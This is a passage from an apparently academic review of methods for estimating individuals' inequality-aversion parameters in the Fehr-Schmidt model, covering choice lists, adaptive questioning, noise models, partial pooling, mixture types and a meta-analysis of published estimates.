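These shares depend on how finely the list divides people. The choices of nearly half the 92 people were also consistent with selfishness, but the smallest price the test offered for helping or harming the other person was 33 cents per euro. Bruhin and colleagues' moderate altruists would pay at most 15 cents, so they would refuse that price just as selfish people would. The middle row, where the two options differ only in what the other person gets, still shows whether such people lean toward helping or harming.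 The highest tipping point for β is 0.4, so the test can't separate a β of 0.45 from one of 0.9. Kerschbamer suggests smaller steps in the middle and a longer list for people who weigh the other's money more than their own.

The test doesn't measure how uncertain a classification is, because each person has only one switching point in each list and a mistake can't be distinguished from a preference. Its assumptions are mild, but they don't hold for quite everyone. Kerschbamer writes that experiments essentially never find people destroying their own money because they are too far ahead, yet two of Blanco and colleagues' 61 subjects preferred (0, 0) to (20, 0).

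Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the test to see whether the strength of people's concern for the other person depends only on who is ahead, and found that it generally does. A researcher needs this to hold in order to turn a switching point into an α or β that also applies to larger or smaller gaps. The nine types require only that the direction of the concern stay the same on each side of equality.

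### Budget lines and random pairs

In a budget-line task, the dictator divides tokens whose value depends on who gets them. Suppose a token is worth $1 to the dictator and $k to the other person. A dictator who is ahead gains from giving one away if β is greater than 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 0.67 when k is one half, 0.5 when k is 1, 0.33 when k is 2 and 0.25 when k is 3. Someone who gives at k = 3 but not at k = 2 has a β between 0.25 and 0.33.

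The same task is nearly useless for estimating α. Once the payoffs are equal, giving another token puts the dictator behind, and the model predicts that they will give it only if α is below −1/(1 + k). Everyone else stops at or before equality, whether their α is 0 or 5. Measuring envy requires a line that slopes the other way, so that the chooser can lower the other person's payoff only by lowering their own.

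Budget lines are more useful for checking the shape of the utility function. If a person repeatedly chooses a split between keeping everything and sharing equally, a curved function is needed to describe their choices. The choices can also be tested for consistency without assuming a formula for utility. If someone chooses A when they could have had B, they shouldn't choose B when they could have A with money left over. Blanco and colleagues report that in 2002 Andreoni and Miller gave people several dictator games with different costs of giving and found that most of them passed a test of this kind.

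Varying how much must be given up for equality also works when the chooser's own money isn't involved. In *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, Gehrke and González Amador (2026) asked 246 parents in Mexico to divide nine tokens, which bought places in a real course on AI, between two of their children. The six scenarios varied how many sessions parents had to give up to equalise the results. About 13 percent of parents always equalised, sometimes giving up almost 90 percent of the possible sessions, while 11 percent maximised the total and the rest were in between. These choices measure a person's view of how others should fare relative to each other, which the Fehr-Schmidt formula leaves out. They don't yield an α or β, because the parent is neither ahead nor behind.

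Another option is to draw pairs of divisions at random and ask which the person prefers. Random pairs cover many sizes of gap, and no visible list prompts people to switch exactly once. But many of the questions are wasted. Under the formula, anyone with a β below 1.5 prefers (12, 5) to (9, 4), so the answer reveals almost nothing. Other pairs involve both parameters. A person who prefers (7, 9) to (10, 2) must have 8β − 2α greater than 3, which rules out some combinations of α and β without putting an upper or lower limit on α alone. Narrowing both down takes many such answers and a statistical model.

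### Choosing the next question

A list of 21 rows includes many questions whose answers are already obvious. If a person takes (20, 0) over (12, 12), there is little point in offering them (5, 5). Starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time would find the switching point in at most five questions, provided the person never makes a mistake, because a single mistake permanently rules out the half that contains the switching point.

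Bayesian designs allow for slips. They update a probability distribution over the person's parameters after each answer, and then ask whichever question has the highest expected information gain. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, write this gain as a difference between two uncertainties:

EIG(q) = H(answer | q) − E[H(answer | q, θ)]

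Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, θ stands for the person's parameters, and E is the average over the current distribution of θ. The first term is how uncertain the answer is now. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known, which is due to noise. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict only because the parameters are unknown.

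Suppose we start with Fehr and Schmidt's rough distribution for β over the values 0, 0.25 and 0.6, and use the logit rule with τ = 1. Asking the person to choose between (20, 0) and (12, 12) gains 0.84 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Offering (17, 17) instead of (12, 12) would gain 0.66 bits, and offering (3, 3) would gain less than 0.01, since almost everyone would keep the $20. If the person chooses (12, 12) in the first question, the probability that their β is 0.6 rises from 40 to 96 percent. If they keep the $20, the other two values of β are about equally likely, and the best next question offers (17, 17) or (18, 18) against (20, 0).

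Fukuda and Inoue multiply the gain by the probability that the respondent will answer, because people may skip questions with too many options. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, a 2018 paper on the same kind of design, divides the gain by the cost of asking. Both methods would need adapting to measure one person's fairness preferences. Fukuda and Inoue estimate the preferences of a whole population and tested their method only in simulations.

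Adaptive questions can also lead people to answer strategically when real money is at stake. Someone who notices that refusing 12 each leads to an offer of 17 each has a reason to refuse, whatever their β. An experimenter can remove this incentive by choosing, before the session starts, which question will determine the payment and making sure to ask it.

A deeper problem is that the gain is calculated within the assumed model. Choosing questions only for what they reveal about α and β gives no priority to questions that could show the formula is wrong. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types*, instead looked for settings of a simple two-player game in which the predictions of four rival models differ most. Engelmann and Strobel's rich game would be a good candidate for distinguishing between models of fairness preferences, since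 people who make identical two-person choices can choose differently in it.

### A design with eight choices

The following design puts together several of these ideas. In every question, the alternative is $10 each.

| Question | Chooser gets | Other gets | Choosing $10 each implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | α above −0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | α above 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | α above 0.33 |
| 4 | 14 | 18 | α above 1 |
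| 5 | 10 | 2 | β above 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | β above 0.33 |
| 7 | 22 | 2 | β above 0.6 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | β above 0.33 |

Experimenters should ask the questions in random order and pay out one of them, chosen at random. Paying out only one keeps people from evening out their earnings across questions.

If the chooser with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 follows the formula exactly, they choose $10 each in questions 1 to 3 and the unequal option in question 4, which puts α between 0.33 and 1. They choose $10 each in questions 5 and 6 and the unequal option in question 7, which puts β between 0.33 and 0.6. Someone who chooses the unequal option in question 2 but not in question 1 has an α between −0.2 and 0, and someone who chooses the unequal option in question 5 has a negative β. A ninth question, offering a person with a negative β $8 for themselves and $2 for the other, would show whether their β is above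 or below −0.33.

The questions allow two checks on consistency. First, within questions 1 to 4, and again within 5 to 7, a person should switch at most once, from the equal option to the unequal one as their own payoff rises. Second, questions 6 and 8 have the same tipping point, although the gap is 12 in one and 6 in the other, so under the linear model the answers should match. If they don't, the person may have made a mistake, or may mind large gaps more than proportionally. Repeating both questions would help to tell which, since a mismatch caused by a mistake is unlikely to recur.

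Even a person whom the model describes perfectly will often deviate from the predicted pattern of answers. At τ = 1, our chooser takes the unequal option in question 4 only 69 percent of the time, because it is worth 10.8 to them and the equal split is worth 10. They answer question 8 as predicted 73 percent of the time. All eight answers match the formula's predictions only about 36 percent of the time, so reading the bounds directly from the table would misplace this person, or make them look inconsistent, more often than not.

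## Estimating individuals from noisy choices

Even a person whom the Fehr-Schmidt model describes perfectly will often give some unexpected answers, so an estimator has to weigh the answers against each other instead of reading bounds off them. The standard tool is the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with given parameters would make exactly the choices they made. If Δ is the utility of option A minus the utility of option B, the logit rule becomes

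P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

and the likelihood of n choices is

L(α, β, τ) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the option the person actually chose. The maximum likelihood estimate is the combination of α, β and τ that makes L largest. A Bayesian estimate multiplies L by a prior distribution and gives a range of plausible values. With three parameters a computer can simply try every combination, since 50 values of each make only 125,000. With seven parameters, as in the model that Stanley and colleagues prefer, even nine values of each make almost 4.8 million, and for their larger models they worked with a weighted sample of combinations instead.

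*Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) derives the logit rule by adding random noise to the utility of each option, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Normally distributed noise gives the similar probit rule. The logit is popular partly because its formula is simple. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next. If a person remembers an earlier answer and repeats it, the estimates will look more precise than they are.

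Utility has no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose one. Suppose the weight on a person's own payoff were a free parameter V instead of 1. Multiplying V, α, β and τ by ten would multiply every Δ by ten and leave every choice probability unchanged, so no number of choices could determine all four. Fehr and Schmidt's formula sets V to 1, which puts τ in units of money. At τ = 1, an option whose utility is one dollar higher is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other.

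Some researchers fix τ at 1 and estimate V, but the raw weights are then hard to compare. Take two people with β = 0.5, one with τ = 1 and the other with τ = 4. With τ fixed, the first would have weights of 1 on own payoff and 0.5 on being ahead, and the second 0.25 and 0.125. The second person would appear to feel a quarter as much guilt, when they only choose less carefully. Dividing the weight on being ahead by V gives β = 0.5 for both. The likelihood in Stanley and colleagues includes both a free V and a temperature, so only their limits and prior on the parameters fix the scale of V.

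### Telling preference from noise

In the earlier choice between (10, 2) and (7, 7), a person with β = 0.3 values the first option at 7.6, so Δ is 0.6, and at τ = 1 they choose it 65 percent of the time. A person with β = 0.1 values it at 9.2, so Δ is 2.2. If their τ is about 3.7, they also choose it 65 percent of the time. The first person is nearly indifferent and fairly careful, while the second clearly prefers the unequal option but is careless. Every pair of β and τ on the line β = 0.375 − 0.075τ gives the same probability. Asking the question a thousand times would measure that probability accurately but would not show which pair is right.

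Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor doesn't help tell the two people apart. With (20, 4) against (14, 14), Δ doubles for both, and both choose the unequal option 77 percent of the time. The second question has to change what equality costs relative to the gap it closes, as (10, 2) against (9, 9) does. The first person then has a Δ of −1.4 and chooses the unequal option 20 percent of the time, while the second has a Δ of 0.2 and chooses it 51 percent of the time.

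The two frequencies determine both parameters. Under the logit rule, the log odds of choosing an option equal Δ/τ. Between the two questions, Δ falls by 2 because the equal option pays the chooser 2 more. For the first person, the log odds also fall by 2, from 0.6 to −1.4, so τ is 1. For the second, they fall by only about 0.55, so τ is about 3.7. We can therefore infer a person's noise scale from how strongly their choices respond to their own money, and then solve for β using either frequency.

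In practice the frequencies are uncertain. If the first description is true, it takes about 14 answers to the second question, on average, to favour the first description over the other by 20 to 1.

With short series, estimation can also fail in two ways. If a person's answers are all consistent with some α and β, the likelihood rises as τ shrinks, so the estimate of τ approaches zero and every α and β between the person's switching points fits equally well. If the answers look like coin tosses, the estimate of τ grows towards infinity, and α and β could take almost any value.

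### Noise in utilities and noise in parameters

The logit rule gives a person fixed parameters and adds noise when they evaluate the options. In a random parameter model, the parameters themselves vary. A person might have a β of 0.2 on one occasion and 0.4 on the next, and each time choose the option they prefer given that β.

The difference is easy to write down for a choice between an unequal option and an equal one. Let g be the chooser's lead in the unequal option and β* the tipping point. Then Δ = g(β* − β), and

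noise in utilities: P(unequal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(β* − β)/τ))

noise in β: P(unequal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β* − β)/s))

where s is the spread of β from one occasion to the next, which has a logistic distribution here. In the first model a larger gap makes choices more consistent, and in the second only the distance from the tipping point matters. For a person with β = 0.5 and τ = 1, the first model predicts the equal option 88 percent of the time in question 6 of the eight-choice design and 73 percent in question 8, where the gap is half as large. The second model predicts the same percentage in both. A mismatch between those two questions can therefore come from the way noise works, as well as from a disproportionate dislike of large gaps.

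Research on risk has treated the choice between these models as a serious problem. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) discusses Apesteguia and Ballester's 2018 result that some standard models with noise in utilities predict that a more risk-averse person is sometimes more likely to pick the riskier option. The same choice frequency can then fit two different levels of risk aversion. Random parameter models avoid such reversals in binary choices. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism but argue that it is too broad, since some models with noise in utilities also avoid these reversals. The linear Fehr-Schmidt model avoids the problem as long as own payoff has a weight of one and τ is held fixed. Δ is then linear in α and in β, so a higher β always makes the equal option more likely when the chooser would otherwise be ahead.

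Random parameter models also have a weakness, which Apesteguia and Ballester pointed out for lotteries in which one option is plainly better. For fairness, no value of α or β makes (6, 6) better than (7, 7), so a random parameter model gives choosing (6, 6) a probability of zero, and a single slip gives the whole series of choices a likelihood of zero. The logit rule at τ = 1 predicts such a slip 27 percent of the time, which seems far too often. A researcher can combine the models by letting the parameters vary and adding a small chance of a random answer.

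Neither kind of noise changes the direction of a person's preference, but *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) found that confusion can also bias choices in one direction. In the experiment, 300 people repeatedly chose between taking a sum for themselves and giving another sum to someone else. One group saw the amounts, and the other had to work them out by adding two numbers. The second group responded less to changes in the amounts and gave significantly more often.

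The harder arithmetic presumably did not change how much these people cared about others. Witzig then showed them the same numbers with no payments attached and asked which was larger. The group doing sums again responded less to the amounts and again less often picked the number that had been their own payment. He suggests that people who are unsure of the numbers fall back on a default expectation that the other person's amount is larger. If a logit model were fitted to the giving choices, part of this effect would appear in the preference parameters. A system that learns from choices that are hard to work out could therefore overestimate people's generosity.

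### When two measurements of the same person disagree

A researcher can measure β from single choices or, as Blanco and colleagues did, from the point at which someone switches in a list of choices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods can give different answers even when the person has a stable preference, if one method is noisier than the other.

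Suppose that everyone has β = 0.3, and so is indifferent between (20, 0) and (14, 14). Suppose also that their measured indifference point has normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 4 in single choices and 2 in lists. If researchers offer (12, 12) as the alternative to (20, 0), 31 percent of people will take it in a single choice, but only 16 percent will give a list answer that implies they would take it. If they offer (16, 16), the figures are 69 and 84 percent. Compared with lists, single choices make people look more averse to being ahead when the offer is (12, 12) and less averse when it is (16, 16), although their preferences are the same throughout. Stable preferences imply only that the single-choice and list shares fall on the same side of 50 percent, and even this holds only if preferences and noise are symmetric and independent of each other.

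O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to choices between safer and riskier options. In 323 earlier experiments and 424 comparisons from two more recent studies, people usually picked the safer option more often in single choices than their valuations implied. Many researchers had taken this pattern as evidence against stable preferences. Under the weaker requirement, only 20 percent of the earlier experiments and 12 percent of the more recent comparisons were inconsistent with stable preferences.

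The more recent studies collected both single choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. Assuming normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected equal average preferences across the two methods in about 80 percent of 84 groups of comparisons. Single choices implied more risk aversion than valuations in about half the groups and less in the rest. A rejection could also mean that the distributions were not normal, and the valuations were somewhat skewed. The theory applies to any choice between two options, but the percentages may not carry over from risk to fairness. A system learning about one user should collect both kinds of answer before concluding that the user's preferences are unstable.

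They also show that extreme measurements tend to be partly noise. Suppose a list puts someone's β at 0.7 in a population that averages 0.3. If preferences and noise have bell-shaped distributions, that person's true β is probably below 0.7. They will take the unequal option more than half the time when offered a choice with a tipping point of exactly 0.7.

### Separate fits and partial pooling

The most direct way to allow for differences between people is to maximise each person's likelihood separately. Each estimate then depends only on that person's choices, but it also fits the noise in them. When Bruhin and colleagues fitted each of their 160 subjects separately, β ranged from −1.98 to nearly 1 in the first session, with a standard deviation of 0.33. That spread reflects both real differences and estimation error.

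Partial pooling estimates the individuals and the population together. A hierarchical model assumes that each person's parameters come from a population distribution, and uses everybody's choices to estimate its mean and spread. In the simplest case the population is normal with mean μ and standard deviation ω, and a person's own choices give an estimate b with standard error s. The combined estimate is

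β̂ = w b + (1 − w) μ, where w = ω² / (ω² + s²)

Suppose a population has a mean preference of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one person's preference, estimated separately, is 0.7. Suppose also that four choices give a standard error of 0.4. Quadrupling the number of choices halves the standard error.

| Choices | Standard error of separate estimate | Weight on own data | Partially pooled β |
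|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The estimate depends mostly on other people's choices when the person has made only four, and mostly on their own once they have made 64. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024), which uses the same kind of model, notes that the amount of shrinkage also depends on the priors for the population's parameters. These priors matter most when there are few choices per person. Pooling the noise scale τ as well keeps its estimate from falling to zero for a perfectly consistent person.

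Shrinkage improves the estimates on average but not for everyone. In this normal case it reduces a person's expected squared error only if their true β lies within √(2ω² + s²) of the population mean. With 16 choices that distance is 0.35, so pooling reduces the expected error for anyone with a β between about −0.05 and 0.65. It increases the error for the other 8 percent, whose β values are the most unusual. If the person in the table has a β of 0.7, they would prefer $10 each to getting $22 while the other person gets $2, but a delegate using the pooled estimate of 0.50 would take the $22.

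Pooling also misrepresents people when it uses the wrong population. Beranek and colleagues found very high values of α more than three times as often among students in Izmir as among those in Nottingham. Shrinking an Izmir student's estimate towards the Nottingham mean would make them look more tolerant of being behind than their own choices suggest. A model can give each group its own mean, but someone has to decide which groups matter. When the range of plausible values for a person is wide, a system acting on their behalf has reason to ask them more questions before relying on the average of other people.

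### Mixtures of types

A finite mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own parameters. If type k makes up a share πₖ of the population and gives a person's choices a likelihood of Lₖ, the likelihood of those choices in the whole model is

L = π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π_K L_K

and the probability that the person belongs to type k is πₖLₖ/L. The researcher sets the number of types, K, and the data determine their parameters and shares.

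Bruhin and colleagues used this method in the experiment introduced earlier. They recruited 200 students from two universities in Zurich in February 2010, and 174 of them came back three months later. In each session the students made 39 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person. In a third of these the student got less than the other person under both options, in another third the student got more under both, and in the rest the student got less under one option and more under the other. The cost of raising or lowering the other person's payoff varied across choices. In one, for example, a student could have 10.10 francs while the other person got 1.90, or 7.30 while the other got 4.70. Three randomly selected decisions per session counted for payment.

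Another 78 choices measured reciprocity by repeating the same decisions after an imagined kind or unkind move by the other person. In one of the kind moves, the other person gave up a division of 5.50 francs for the student and 5.30 for themselves. The student could then choose between 10.50 for themselves and 2.70 for the other person, or 6.90 and 3.90. Any difference from the student's choice in the version without the prior move would be due to reciprocity.

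Of the 174 students who returned, Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 because these students switched back and forth so often that their estimated τ was very large and their other parameters were not identified. The remaining 160 fell into three types. The table gives the estimates in Fehr and Schmidt's notation, with the February figure before the May one.

| Type | Share (%) | α | β | τ in francs |
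|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41, 36 | −0.16, −0.19 | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47, 54 | −0.07, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.10 | 0.31, 0.20 |
| Behindness averse | 12, 10 | 0.44, 0.33 | −0.15, −0.05 | 1.25, 0.67 |

The α of 0.44 for behindness-averse students confirms the conversion error described earlier. Their β is not statistically different from zero. For the two altruistic types, reciprocity mattered less than payoffs, but its effect wasn't trivial. After a kind act, strong altruists who were ahead would pay 1.59 to give the other person 1, up from 0.86.

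The types also differ in noise. In February, τ was about four times as large for behindness-averse students as for moderate altruists. A model with a single type estimated τ at about 0.63 francs, while the median student's separate fit implied about 0.29. The single-type estimate is higher because it counts differences between people as noise, but the separate estimates are also a little too low because they fit some of the noise.

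A fourth type improved the fit, but Bruhin and colleagues preferred three because that number gave the clearest assignment of people to types relative to the gain in fit. The fourth type only split the moderate altruists, and several of its parameters changed significantly between the sessions. With two types, the behindness-averse group disappeared. They stress that no purely selfish type emerged, but in the four-type model for May, about a quarter of the students belonged to a group that could be considered selfish, since its members would pay only about 3 cents to give the other person a dollar.

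In the three-type model, no type's share or parameters changed significantly over the three months. This is only weak evidence of stability for the behindness-averse type, because its estimates were imprecise. Only 57 percent of the students assigned to that type in May had also been assigned to it in February, compared with 84 percent for the strong altruists.

Nearly every student belonged to one type with a probability close to one. This doesn't show that people come in three kinds, because small differences in fit accumulate over 117 choices. If each choice is on average 5 percent more likely under one type than another, the whole series is about 300 times more likely under that type, even for someone who lies between the two.

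Bruhin and colleagues then tested whether individual estimates predict behaviour better than types do. In ten trust games, each student could repay another person's trust at a cost that varied from game to game. In two other games they could pay to reward or punish someone. The table shows the percentage of variation that each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Trust games | Reward and punishment |
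|---|---|---|
| Personality, ability and demographics | 6 | 4 |
| The same, plus types | 35 | 27 |
| The same, plus individual estimates | 34 | 25 |
| The same, plus both | 37 | 30 |

Three types did as well as 160 sets of individual parameters, probably because the separate fits captured noise as well as preferences. But individual differences within a type still carried some information, as the last row shows. In the trust games, the best prediction put a weight of 0.65 on a person's type and 0.30 on their departure from it. Partial pooling likewise discounts departures without ignoring them, but Bruhin and colleagues did not test a partially pooled model. The case for pooling within types is not settled, because the weight on departures was negative in the reward and punishment games.

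Some predictions based on the types were also wrong. Behindness-averse students were predicted never to repay trust, but they did so about as often as moderate altruists. Both altruistic types were predicted never to punish anyone, but they punished people who took 9 francs and left them 3 when an equal split was available. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and hostility were more obvious in these games. They also caution that all the subjects were students and that none of the 39 choices offered an equal division. The lack of an equal option might be why they found no inequality-averse type. About a quarter of Kerschbamer's subjects, who could always choose €10 each, were inequality averse.

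The assumed shape of the population can greatly affect estimates for people in a minority. Suppose a student's own choices put α at 0.44 with a standard error of 0.2. Assuming a normal population with the same mean and spread as the three February types would shrink the estimate to 0.18. Assuming a mixture of the three types instead gives an 83 percent probability that the student is behindness averse and an average α of 0.35. The mixture reduces how far estimates are pulled toward the majority for people who resemble a minority type, but not for someone who resembles nobody else in the sample.

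### Testing recovery and choosing the number of questions

Before questioning real people, a researcher can simulate players with known parameters and check whether the method recovers them, as Stanley and colleagues did. The test for a set of fairness questions goes as follows.

1. Fix the questions, the choice rule and the estimation method, including any priors.
2. Choose true values of α, β and τ that cover everyone the method might meet. Include negative values, very high ones and careless people. Drawing only from the expected population would hide the harm that shrinkage does to unusual people.
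3. For each combination, calculate the probability of every answer and draw a random set of answers. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Fit each set of answers exactly as if it came from a real person, and record any failures.
5. Compare the estimates with the truth. The average error shows bias, the spread shows precision, and a 95 percent interval should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. A high correlation between true and estimated values is not enough, because estimates that are all half the true size correlate perfectly with it.
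6. Repeat the test with more questions, fewer questions and different priors.

A large-sample formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. If τ is known, a choice between an unequal and an equal division provides information about α or β equal to

(g/τ)² × P × (1 − P)

where g is the gap in the unequal option and P is the probability of choosing it. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. The formula extends to an unknown τ, and for a chooser with α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and τ = 1 it gives the following standard errors for the eight-choice design.

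| Times through the eight questions | Choices | α | β | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 160 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The first row is too optimistic, which is one reason to run the simulation. About a third of the time, all eight answers match the formula's predictions, and a separate fit would then put τ at zero.

The right number of choices depends on what the estimates are for. Suppose a delegate must decide whether to accept an offer that this person would turn down if their α were above 0.5. Their true α is 0.8, so the estimate must be accurate to within 0.3. A 95 percent chance of deciding correctly requires a standard error of about 0.18, which takes six rounds, or 48 choices. If the threshold were 0.7, the same confidence would take about 50 rounds, but a mistake would harm the person less because they are closer to indifferent.

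Better questions can replace a lot of repetition. The design is much weaker for α than for β because its questions about being behind involve smaller gaps and mostly have tipping points far from 0.8. A choice between $10 each and an allocation of $18 to the chooser and $28 to the other person has a tipping point of exactly 0.8 and a gap of $10. Under the formula, this one question provides more than four times as much information about α as all eight others together. A larger gap helps only if the noise is in utilities, and adds nothing if α itself varies from one occasion to the next.

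For this reason the researcher should also simulate people who break the model's assumptions and fit the model to their choices anyway. Suppose confusion of the kind Witzig studied makes the equal option seem 50 cents better than it is. In a choice with a gap of g, this adds 0.5/g to the apparent β of someone who is ahead. A person with a true β of 0.5 would appear to have a β of 0.56 in choices with a gap of 8 and 0.525 in choices with a gap of 20. More answers to the same questions would make the estimate more precise without removing the error, but comparing estimates from small and large gaps could reveal it.

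## How estimates change with the game, beliefs and experience

A precise estimate from one kind of choice may still be wrong for another. The best evidence on how much estimates vary is a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, who searched for every published or unpublished estimate of the Fehr-Schmidt parameters from 1999 to 2022. Its latest version, from December 2022, covers 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles. About three quarters of the studies used students.

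The simple averages are 0.33 for α and 0.25 for β, but they count a rough estimate as much as a precise one and let a few articles dominate. One article alone contributed 21 values of α. Nunnari and Pozzi therefore fitted a model with several levels:

aᵢⱼ = α₀ + uᵢ + wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the jth estimate from study i, α₀ is the overall mean, uᵢ is how far the study as a whole lies from that mean, wᵢⱼ is how far the estimate lies from the rest of its study, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. Fitting the model gives a mean α of 0.469 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.64) and a mean β of 0.331 (0.27 to 0.39). An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), used only 85 estimates and put the mean α at 0.426.

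These intervals measure the uncertainty in the average across studies, but they are a poor guide to what the next study will find. Sampling error accounts for only 0.02 percent of the variation in α and less than 1 percent of the variation in β, so larger samples would remove almost none of it. Of the variation in α, 58 percent is between studies and 42 percent is between estimates from the same study.

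Both averages satisfy Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions, but many of the individual estimates don't. Of the 57 estimates of α that are zero or negative, 36 are significantly below zero, as are 12 of the estimates of β. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, but α is no larger than β in 83 of the 140 cases with estimates of both. The average α is higher than the average β only because some studies found very large values of α.

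Nunnari and Pozzi also calculate from the averages that people would pay 49 cents to give someone a dollar when ahead and 87 cents to take a dollar from someone when behind. The second figure contains the same conversion error as Bruhin and colleagues' price for behindness-averse students, and should be about 32 cents. On these averages, then, people would pay more to help someone poorer than to hurt someone richer.

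α and β are almost uncorrelated across the 140 pairs (correlation 0.04). Most of the pairs are group averages, so this doesn't show whether a person with a high α also tends to have a high β, although Nunnari and Pozzi take it as a sign that the two are separate traits. Blanco and colleagues' data on individuals are better evidence, and they also show no clear relationship.

Missing results may have distorted the averages too. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the truth, but hardly any imprecise estimates of α are strongly negative. Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for this by estimating what a study with no sampling error would find, which lowered α to 0.34 and raised β to 0.40. When they left out the estimates whose standard errors they had to approximate, the corrected α was only 0.19. They don't consider this compelling evidence of publication bias, partly because some tasks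 cannot produce a negative α. But even if no results were suppressed, the absence of negative estimates means that the average α is probably too high.

### The original calibration

Fehr and Schmidt based their own estimates on ultimatum games. They inferred α from the smallest share that responders accept, which is α/(1 + 2α) in their model.

| Share of people | Smallest share accepted | α |
|---|---|---|
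| 30% | any | 0 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 33% | 1 |
| 10% | 44% | 4 |

Fehr and Schmidt's mean α, which measures aversion to having less than others, is 0.85. That is nearly twice the average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, and the tenth of people with the highest α account for almost half of Fehr and Schmidt's mean. Fehr and Schmidt based their values for β, which measures aversion to having more than others, on proposers' offers in the ultimatum game. They assigned 0.6 to the 40 percent who proposed an equal split, 0.25 to those who offered slightly less and zero to the rest. Their mean β is very close to Nunnari and Pozzi's.

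Fehr and Schmidt then used these values to predict behaviour in four other games. In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Shaked (2005) attacked this step. He argued that the ultimatum data fit many distributions of α and β. An equal offer shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt also had no data on the same people in both roles, so they could not know which α went with which β.

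He also showed that the choice of 0.6 for β matters. In one of the four games, a single proposer makes an offer to five responders, and one of those who accept gets the deal. The model predicts an offer close to zero if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer's β is below 5/6. With 30 percent of people selfish, the chance of at least one selfish responder among five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, which is close to the roughly 80 percent in the experiment. But if the most generous 40 percent had a β of 0.84 instead of 0.6, they would no longer meet the condition on β, and the predicted share of offers close to zero would drop to 50 percent.

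Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in a reply also titled *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, said they had never claimed that their distribution was the only possible one. They called 0.84 extreme, since a person with a β of just 0.8 would give up a dollar to give a poorer person 25 cents. They also acknowledged that their explanation of cooperation needs some people with a β of at least 0.6 in a game where people contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish those who don't. Any value from 0.6 to 0.83 would therefore have fitted all the games. For the punishment game, they had also assumed that α and β are perfectly correlated, which later evidence does not support.

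Part of the dispute was about wording. Fehr and Schmidt called their test "rather crude" in 1999, but said in a later survey that the model made "quantitatively accurate predictions". They defended the stronger phrase by citing new experiments. In *On Inequity Aversion* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2009), a reply to a further critique by Binmore and Shaked, they said they would be happy to call the exercise a parameterization. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) sided with them and called that critique deeply flawed.

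The two sides agree that the 1999 values are one distribution among many that fit ultimatum games, and this is the point that matters for estimating individuals. The values were good enough to show that a mix of selfish and inequality-averse people could explain several puzzling results at once, but they are a poor starting point for partial pooling, particularly for α.

### Games and individual choices

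The kind of task explains much of the variation in estimates. Nunnari and Pozzi distinguish strategic games, in which a person's earnings also depend on what others do, from individual choices such as dictator games and menus.

| | Strategic games | Individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean α | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Median α | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Mean β | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Median β | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Someone with an α of 0.63 would reject any offer below 28 percent of the sum, while someone with an α of 0.12 would accept anything above 10 percent. Someone with a β of 0.11 would pay up to 12 cents to give a poorer person a dollar, and someone with a β of 0.31 would pay up to 45 cents. After weighting by study, the gap between games and individual choices narrows for β (0.23 in games and 0.37 in individual choices) but widens for α (0.83 in games and 0.24 in individual choices). A machine that learned α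 in one setting and used it in the other could make serious mistakes.

Only two of the studies had estimates from both settings, so most of this comparison is between different people. Measurement also contributes to the difference, because studies using ultimatum games usually record a negative α as zero, which raises the average.

One explanation is that games make people see each other as opponents. Nunnari and Pozzi take this idea from Fehr, Naef and Schmidt, who suggested that competition weakens people's concern for the total payoff. If rivalry makes another person's dollar worth c less to the chooser, whoever is ahead, then α rises by c and β falls by c. In the simple averages, α is 0.51 higher in games and β is 0.20 lower. In the weighted averages, the differences are 0.59 and 0.14. Judging by the fall in β, rivalry of this kind could explain only about a quarter to two fifths of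 the rise in α.

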